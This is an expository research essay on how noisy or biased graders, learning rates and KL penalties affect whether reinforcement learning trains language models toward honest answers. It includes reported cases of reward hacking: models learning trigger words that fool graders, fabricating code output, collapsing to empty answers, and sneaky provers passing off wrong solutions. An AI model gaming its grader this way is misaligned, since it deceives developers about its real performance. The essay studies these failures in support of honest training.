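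The advantage disappears quickly if the checks are unreliable. Suppose the verifier wrongly withholds 10% of payments, whether the answer is true or false. True answers now fail 10% of the time and false ones 10.9% of the time. The gap has hardly changed, but detecting it takes about 18,500 samples instead of 800.

Without the baseline, every undetected lie earns a reward of 1, so training makes that lie more likely. True answers still gain more on average, but a model that happens to tell several undetected lies early in training will drift towards lying.

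### Shared coins

Much of the noise in a scoring rule comes from the verifier's coin flips, and training can cancel part of it by scoring two answers with the same flips. The payment is 1 − (b − q)², where q is the reported fraction of satisfying assignments and b is 1 if a random assignment passes the test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true fraction is 0.8 and the false report is 0.7.

| Report | Payment if the test passes | Payment if it fails | Average payment |
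|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 (false) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Difference | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

If the verifier tests a separate assignment for each report, the payment has a standard deviation of 0.24 for the true report and 0.16 for the false one. The variance of the difference is 0.24² + 0.16² = 0.0832, so the gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors after 4 × 0.0832/0.01², or about 3,300, pairs of answers. If the verifier tests both reports on the same assignment, the difference is either 0.05 or −0.15. Its standard deviation is then 0.08, and 256 pairs are enough.

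Sharing the test reduces the number of pairs by a larger factor when the gap is smaller. For a true fraction of p, the number with a shared test is 16p(1 − p)/Δ, which is inversely proportional to the gap instead of its square. For twenty variables, a p of 0.8 and a report that is off by one, the number falls from about 6 × 10²³ to about three trillion, which is still far too many for a single question.

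These figures cover only pairs with one true and one false report. Such pairs make up half of all pairs when π = 1/2 and about 2% when π = 0.01. The verifier must also pick the assignment after the model has produced both reports. Otherwise, the model could adapt its answer to the test.

Shared tests don't affect a rational prover's choice, because they leave both average payments unchanged. But they can make training less efficient under some payment rules. In the one-bit majority protocol, a shared test makes one claim win exactly when the other loses. The difference in payments then has twice the variance it would have with separate tests, so detecting the gap takes twice as many pairs. In the path protocol, sharing tests doesn't change this variance, because the honest payment is constant.

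### Training while the model changes

The sample counts so far apply to a policy that stays fixed while evidence accumulates. In practice, the model changes after every sample or batch, so randomness in the early rewards affects which answers it tries later. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between actions with random rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from slot machines, and the actions are called arms.

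In the most encouraging theorem, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove in *Small steps no more* that if all average rewards differ, policy gradient with any constant learning rate chooses the best action with probability approaching 1. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to policies that compute their scores from shared features of the actions, under certain conditions on those features.

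The theorem, like Azar and Micali's strict inequality, holds for a gap of any size, and it sets no limit on how long training takes. The simulations in *Small steps no more* had four actions, a gap of 0.15 and reward noise of only 0.1. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best action at a learning rate of 100, as were three in ten at 1,000.

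Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, study how the learning rate affects regret in the two-answer model. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, which here is Δ times the number of false answers. For rewards between −1 and 1, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of samples if the learning rate is slightly below Δ, but it can grow as a power of the number of samples if the learning rate is slightly above Δ.

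A random walk explains the threshold. Each sample raises the logarithm of the odds by 2ηπ(1 − π)Δ on average, with a variance of about 4η²s²π(1 − π). The ratio of the two does not depend on π. In the continuous-time approximation used by Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, it follows that a model starting at even odds will at some point fall to odds of 1/k with probability

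k^(−Δ/(ηs²)).

At odds of 1/k, the model tries the true answer about once in k samples, so recovery takes at least that long. If η is above Δ/s², the chance of falling to odds of 1/k shrinks more slowly than 1/k, so these rare bad runs add more samples on average as k grows. Baudry and colleagues likewise note that a learning rate below about Δ/s² is enough when the rewards are less noisy.

They also ran 10,000 simulations at each of four learning rates. One action gave a reward of +1 or −1 with an average of 0.1, and the other gave the same two values with an average of zero, so s was about 1.

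| Learning rate | Chance of ever falling to odds of 1/100 (formula) | Runs that did worse than random choice over 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 10% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 40% | 15.5% |

A safe learning rate must shrink along with the gap Δ, and each update moves the model in proportion to the gap. Training time therefore grows with 1/Δ², as in the simple count. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of Δ/2, Baudry and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, on average, at most about 4% of 20,000 answers are false. With a gap of 0.01, the same guarantee requires two million answers.

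Setting the learning rate this way requires a lower bound on the gap, which a protocol with a proven reward gap supplies. Without such a bound, Baudry and colleagues suggest a learning rate of √(log T/T) for a run of T samples, which keeps the average loss per sample to about √(log T/T). This guarantee is of little use until √(log T/T) drops below Δ, which takes roughly 120,000 samples for a gap of 0.01. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, also use the length of the run to set the learning rate, but shrink it exponentially during training.

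### A false answer that is nearly as good

Two answers are an easy case. With more answers, the learning rate may have to be as small as about the square of the reward gap, and training would take correspondingly longer.

Lattimore constructs an example with one best action, a second whose reward is lower by Δ, and others whose reward is lower by 1. The poor actions quickly become rare, and their probability shifts to the top two. An action's average update is proportional to its current probability, so whichever of the two is slightly more likely gains probability faster. Unless the learning rate is below some multiple of Δ², noise determines which one gets ahead, and the second-best action does so with a probability that does not shrink as Δ does. Training can then remain stuck on it for a very long time.

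The proof requires only about as many poor actions as the logarithm of the run length divided by the gap. It covers the continuous-time version of the algorithm, but simulations of the ordinary version at a gap of 0.002 show the same behaviour. The effect seems to disappear when there is only one poor action.

Training could fail in a similar way when the answer is a count of satisfying assignments. It would soon eliminate the absurd counts, but then only a reward gap of 4⁻ⁿ would separate the true count from its neighbours.

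Small enough steps avoid the problem. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, guarantees logarithmic regret, up to a further logarithmic factor from the step size, if

η ≤ Δ²/(120 × D × log(nk)),

where D is the largest gap between the best action and any other, n the number of samples and k the number of actions. With Δ = 0.01, D = 1, ten actions and a billion samples, the learning rate must be below 4 × 10⁻⁸. The resulting limit on the number of wrong answers grows roughly with 1/Δ³, so a gap ten times smaller allows a thousand times as many.

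Mei and colleagues' 2023 paper had already claimed logarithmic regret for a learning rate proportional to Δ². Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small problem in the argument, and expects the corrected version to give a power of the logarithm instead.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Enough samples overcome any amount of noise if the rewards are correct on average. But the grader (the program, model or person that assigns rewards in training) may also make errors that favour one answer. If it over-rewards false answers by an average of β₀ relative to true ones, the model trains on a reward gap of Δ − β₀. Once β₀ exceeds Δ, training favours false answers, and more samples make this more certain.

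Suppose a grader reverses 20% of its 0-or-1 verdicts at random, regardless of the answer. A true answer that should receive a 1 half the time still does, but a gap of 0.01 in expected reward between the true and false answers shrinks to 0.006. Training then needs about 2.8 times as many samples, but it still moves towards honesty. Random reversals can change that direction only if they affect more than half of all verdicts.

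Now suppose the grader's only error is to pass 2% of the false answers that should fail. True answers pass 50% of the time. False answers should pass 49% of the time, but the grader also passes 2% of the remaining 51%. This raises their pass rate to 50.02%, so they earn slightly more than true answers. With a gap of 0.01, a rare one-sided error can therefore do more damage than a random error ten times as frequent.

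Adding the same amount to every payment, such as 0.3, does no harm because the baseline cancels it. A rational prover would respond to bias in the same way as a trained model, because bias changes the average payments. But a small bias reverses a rational prover's choice immediately, while a model in training may take a long time to follow. A net advantage of 0.005 for lying, for example, reaches two standard errors only after about 160,000 samples.

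### A penalty for changing the model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. Let π₀ be the original probability of the true answer and β the weight of the penalty. Leaving out a constant, training then maximises

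πΔ − β[π log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

π/(1 − π) = exp(Δ/β) × π₀/(1 − π₀),

so even perfect training multiplies the odds of honesty only by exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1 the factor is 1.105. A model that was honest 50% of the time ends up honest 52.5% of the time, and one that was honest 1% of the time reaches 1.1%. More samples do not change this, since the limit is the optimum itself and not an effect of noise.

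Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper analyses a closely related case, entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. With a fixed set of answers, this is a KL penalty relative to a policy that chooses each answer equally often. With exact gradients, the distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially, much faster than without the penalty. But that optimum is a compromise between earning reward and spreading out the probabilities, so with the figures above the model would still settle at 52.5%, only sooner.

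Here a larger budget does help, because it scales the rewards but not the penalty. With a budget of 10, the factor rises to exp(1), and a model that started at 50% ends at 73%. Reaching 99% takes a budget of about 46, or about 500 billion if the gap is 4⁻²⁰. If the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, the budget again has no effect. In the 0-or-1 lottery with s = 1/2, this division doubles a gap of 0.01 to 0.02 and brings the model to 55%.

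A developer can instead reduce β by the same factor, which has the same effect on the optimum. Either change also weakens the penalty's protection against a biased grader, because a net advantage for lying multiplies the odds of a false answer in the same way.

### Pooling small gaps over many questions

So far, every sample has come from the same question. A real model answers many questions, and training on one can change its behaviour on others. In the extreme case, a single parameter controls how often the model is honest on all questions. The average update then depends on the average gap across questions. The 40,000 samples needed for a gap of 0.01 can then come from 40,000 different questions, one sample from each.

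The reward gap can greatly overstate how many samples pooled training needs, because it describes only the worst input. Suppose half of the questions have a gap of 0.1 and the other half a gap of 4⁻²⁰. The average gap is 0.05, so the signal reaches two standard errors after about 1,600 samples. The model then becomes honest on the second half as well, even though lying there would barely reduce its reward.

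A rational prover would treat the two kinds of question separately, and a model may learn to do so too. If different parameters control its honesty on each kind, training on the first half of the questions doesn't make it more honest on the second half, where it still needs 5 × 10²⁴ samples to learn honesty. How much small gaps add up therefore depends on whether the model generalises from one question to another, which the payment rule does not determine.

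Pooling also adds noise, because even honest answers earn different amounts on different questions. If true answers earn 0.30 on one question and 0.81 on another, a single baseline of about 0.55 penalises honest answers to the first and rewards any answer to the second. The training algorithm can avoid most of this noise by sampling several answers to each question and comparing each payment with the average for that question.

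Dishonesty learned on some questions spreads to others as easily as honesty does. Suppose the reward gap favours the truth by 0.01 on 90% of questions, but the grader's errors favour false answers by 0.2 on the other 10%. The average gap is 0.009 − 0.02 = −0.011, which favours lying. With a single shared parameter, this signal reaches two standard errors after about 33,000 samples, and the model learns to lie on all questions, including the 90% where lying lowers its reward.

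## Language models trained with imperfect graders

The reward gap is known in the two-answer model, but when developers train a language model, it depends on how often the grader makes mistakes, which they rarely know. Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers questions with checkable answers, such as maths or programming problems, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes its check and 0 to one that fails. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward, used as a baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

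### The gap a grader leaves

A grader's true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. These are also the average rewards for right and wrong answers, so

Δ = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. A grader that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors at these rates turn a true reward r of 0 or 1 into an average reward of 0.7r + 0.2. Such errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as in the two-answer model.

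In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) varied the gap directly. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. The grader ran each program on test cases, then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

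| Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Reward gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy fell as the reward gap fell, and the model unlearned almost everything once wrong answers earned slightly more than right ones. That drop is much larger than the gap would suggest, since a gap of +0.3 raised accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that as the model gets worse, it writes longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, lowering the gap further.

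The theory predicts that any positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy and that noise only slows training. The experiment doesn't test this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still far apart. With a KL penalty, the theory instead predicts a lower final accuracy for a smaller gap.

At a gap of 0.3, passing wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the theory's error rates suggest that rejecting right answers does more harm. The model's error rate falls as 1/t² over time t if the grader never rejects a right answer, and as 1/t if it sometimes does. These rates also apply only to a nearly perfect model.

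Their equation does predict the observed order for a model that is usually wrong. It makes the average update proportional to Δ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.19 with the strict grader, which seldom rewards an answer, and 0.44 with the lenient one. The strict grader's average update is therefore 2.3 times as large. With groups of eight answers, this advantage shrinks to about 25%, because the strict grader rewards none of the answers in 73% of groups, and those groups cause no update.

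*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same order for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean grader, 47.8 when the grader rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. The reward gap was 0.9 in both noisy settings.

In these experiments, the gap is known in advance and is the same for every wrong answer, which isn't true with most real graders. But the grader has to check each answer in full before it flips a coin, and rational proofs are meant to avoid full checks.

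### Flipping groups and flipping answers

Grading errors that leave the same reward gap can harm training by different amounts, depending on how they are distributed within a group of answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and measured roughly what share of test cases its programs passed. When they flipped 10% of verdicts, leaving a gap of 0.8, the best score was 0.891 if each flip affected a whole group and 0.864 if it affected a single answer. Training without flipped verdicts reached 0.900.

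Flipping every grade in a group reverses the differences between its answers' rewards without changing their size. If this happens with probability p, the average difference is 1 − 2p times the correct one. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping every grade rewards them all equally, so the model doesn't change. If each grade instead flips independently with probability 10%, the grader rewards at least one wrong answer in 57% of such groups. When it rewards only one, that answer's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average.

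With whole-group flips, scores late in training stayed within one point of those from clean training at flip rates up to 20%, but dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The evidence for the result at 20% is weak, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 and there are only 90 validation problems.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30% of its verdicts, although the reward gap was then twice as large (0.4 instead of 0.2). The reward gap alone therefore doesn't predict how a particular model will respond, even when the errors are random.

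### Wrong answers that always pass

Youden's index averages over the wrong answers a model gives, while the reward gap of a rational proof compares the expected reward for the correct answer with the highest expected reward for any wrong one. The two measures agree when the grader's errors are random, because such errors affect all wrong answers equally. But if an otherwise accurate grader passes every answer containing a certain word, and 5% of the model's wrong answers contain it, Youden's index is 0.95 while the reward gap is zero.

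In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built imperfect graders. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an error-free grader. Random grading errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning.

Final accuracy was lower when a particular word made the grader pass any answer. Gupta and Joshi list 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

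If the best lie earns the same reward as the truth, a perfect prover is indifferent between them. But training a language model still favors the lie, because the model can't yet produce the truth reliably. At 20% accuracy, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, while an answer containing a word that the grader always rewards earns 1 every time. Once every answer contains that word, all rewards are equal, so training no longer favors any answer over another.

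As a model learns to use a trigger word, the effect on its accuracy depends on what other behaviour accompanies the word. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this effect with a *conditional advantage*, the average normalised reward that a perfect grader would give to answers containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

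The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how accurate the trained models would be. In another test, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and the models' accuracy stalled at a mediocre level. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

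With a perfect grader at every tenth step, progress was delayed rather than stalling at a plateau. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader at every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept using the trigger, though they now also reasoned correctly.

Training also leads models to exploit such weaknesses in real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge, a language model, could be swayed by stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted.

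A false positive does harm only if the model can learn to produce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that naturally let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps.

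### Systematic rejection

Egashira and colleagues found that models can work around a grader that wrongly rejects a whole style of answer. When the grader rejected all English answers, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic. A right answer in an accepted style still earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so an honest strategy with the full reward gap remained available.

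Some systematic rejections are harmful. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that, among a language-model judge's errors, only the patterned rejections spread to new questions. If the judge consistently rejects a certain kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions that call for it. Using several judges doesn't help when they all reject the same kind of answer.

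Cai and colleagues report a result that the reward gap does not explain. Their grader passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. A right answer therefore earned an average reward of at least 0.55 and a wrong one 0.2, a gap of at least 0.35. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3 to 17.6 after training. This may be because a hash of the question and answer determined each verdict, so a wrong answer that passed once would pass again whenever the model repeated it.

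Correcting the rewards for the known error rates raised the score to 31.2 with one method and 31.9 with another. The simpler method replaces each reward R with (R − false-positive rate)/Δ, which equals the true reward on average. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values directly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in normalisation rather than the correction.

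### Wrong answer keys and suspicious gains

When the answer key is wrong, the reward gap on that question is −1, because the grader rewards the key's answer and rejects the right one. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training on such keys left models 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than training on clean data. Human errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. They also dispute earlier claims that models learn well from entirely wrong keys, because many of the supposedly wrong answers in the data behind those claims were right.

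Losing only 8–10% is still surprising if every key is wrong, but some models improve under almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark from random rewards, which have a gap of zero, and 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or GRPO may amplify behaviour the model already had. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so improvement under a noisy grader is weak evidence that the model learned from the reward gap. Rad and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because their Qwen model barely improved at a gap of zero.

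A grader's error rates can also change during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that score answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. Gupta and Joshi report that under the weaker medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A reward gap measured before training may therefore be much larger than the gap later in training.

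### Paying for "I don't know"

Even a perfect grader can reward dishonesty if it marks every answer as either right or wrong. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so admitting ignorance never scores higher than guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that common benchmarks score answers this way. It proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. "I don't know" still earns 0, and a guess now earns

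p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.) A model with a confidence of 0.5 then earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 by guessing, so it gains a full point by abstaining.

Payments now range from −3 to 1, so that one-point gain is a quarter of the range. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know", so the gain from abstaining is t − p. This is the payment rule for NP problems, with "I don't know" in place of "no". Raising the target to 0.9 increases the penalty to 9 points and the gain from abstaining at p = 0.5 to 4 points, but the normalised gap grows only from 0.25 to 0.4.

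Training can teach a model to abstain when its confidence is well below the target, but this will be difficult near the target. In the two-answer model, with a target of 0.75 and a model that abstains half the time, the signal reaches two standard errors after about 36 samples at a confidence of 0.5, and after about 15,000 at 0.74. But mistakes near the target matter little under this rule because they barely reduce the expected reward.

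*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier training methods with fixed penalties for errors. TruthRL uses GRPO with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Because each model learns only one target, changing the penalty generally means retraining or switching models. The paper proposes a method that lets the user set the target for a single trained model, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

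Grader errors shift the threshold for answering. Suppose the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. An answer that is right with probability p then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.7p, which exceeds 0.75 only if p is above 0.93. A model trained to the nominal target of 0.75 would learn to withhold answers it has a 90% chance of getting right.

### Brier rewards for stated confidence

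A model can also state how confident it is instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is Brier's rule, which also paid for counts of satisfying assignments. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

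p² − (p − q)².

A model that honestly reports its confidence earns p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right, so it also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. As with miscounts, small errors reduce the reward very little. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, claiming 60% confidence loses only 0.01, while claiming 90% loses 0.16. Rescaling rewards from the range −1 to 1 halves these losses, the larger to 0.08.

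On hard questions, the calibration term shrinks the reward gap between a better and a worse answer, but it shrinks the noise almost as much. Suppose one answer is right 10% of the time and another 5%. Right/wrong rewards separate them by 0.05, while p² separates them by only 0.0075. The noise shrinks because a model that states low confidence receives a small reward even when it is right. In the two-answer model, with both answers equally likely at the start, detecting the better one takes about 440 samples with right/wrong rewards and 580 with the combined reward.

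The logarithmic rule would not work for the confidence term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model could improve its reward under this rule by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average at an honest confidence of 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Under Brier's rule, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is never negative.

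*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its method produced much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, meaning that the model's stated confidence was closer to its actual rate of right answers. Accuracy was about as high, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. The method also beat separate classifiers that estimate a model's confidence after training.

A Brier reward can also act on a model's answer probabilities directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for a model that picks one option a with probability pₐ. It pays cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Treating the reward as fixed while computing the gradient ∇, the average update is

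Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇ Σ (cₐ − pₐ)².

The last sum is the Brier loss, so training on sampled options lowers it on average. If option A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, this reward stops pushing the model towards A once it chooses A 60% of the time, while a right/wrong reward keeps pushing that probability towards 100%.

*ConfTuner* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model with a Brier score on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible confidence statements. It proves that the loss is lowest when the model always gives the statement closest to its true probability of being right.

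All of these methods require the verifier to find out whether the answer was right, at least during training. If the grader is faulty, the model learns to predict the grader's verdict instead of the truth. With the error rates from the abstention example, a perfectly trained model would state 45% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

### Provers trained against weaker judges

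Some designs train the prover and the verifier together, for cases where no reliable grader will be available later. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), an early example, trains a smaller verifier against a helpful prover and a sneaky one that tries to pass off wrong solutions as correct. As training went on, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The flaws in these solutions also became more localised and harder for people with limited time to spot. The number of steps measures how hard it is to find a successful lie, which matters for a prover with limited computing power, but it doesn't measure how much less the prover is rewarded for that lie than for an honest answer.

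*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on difficult questions about short stories. In debates between versions of the model, the initial version won 31% of rounds and the fully trained version won 67%. These figures measure debating skill, not the advantage of honesty, because either version could be arguing for the wrong answer.

Judge accuracy measures the honest debater's average advantage. If exactly one debater is right and the judge picks that debater with probability a, the average reward gap over the questions is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so a judge who is right 70% of the time leaves a gap of 0.4. According to the paper's title, training improved judge accuracy, so the average gap grew, though it may still be negative on some questions.

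A newer design, from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses a solver to find the answer and a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator plays a faithful or a sneaky role with equal probability, and in the sneaky role it must argue for a wrong answer. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, the verifier accepts faithful translations of correct solutions and rejects convincing fakes.

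That theorem applies to players who have already reached an equilibrium. It doesn't bound how much a lie loses when training stops early, though prover–estimator debate does so under its own strong assumptions. Measured win rates have a similar limitation because they compare honest play only with the lies that training has found so far. A better liar could close the measured gap even if the payment rule stayed the same, whereas the proven gap of a rational proof holds against every wrong strategy its assumptions allow.

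A developer could also ask a model after each task whether it cheated, and reward the reply separately. Suppose an accepted reply earns 1, and a judge accepts 95% of true confessions, because a confession shows where to look, but catches only 20% of false denials. A model that cheated then earns 0.95 on average by confessing and 0.80 by denying, a gap of 0.15 in favour of honesty. If confessing also forfeited a task reward of 1, denying would earn 0.85 more than confessing. The two rewards therefore have to stay separate, but then a model that cheats and confesses receives both, so the confession reward doesn't discourage cheating.
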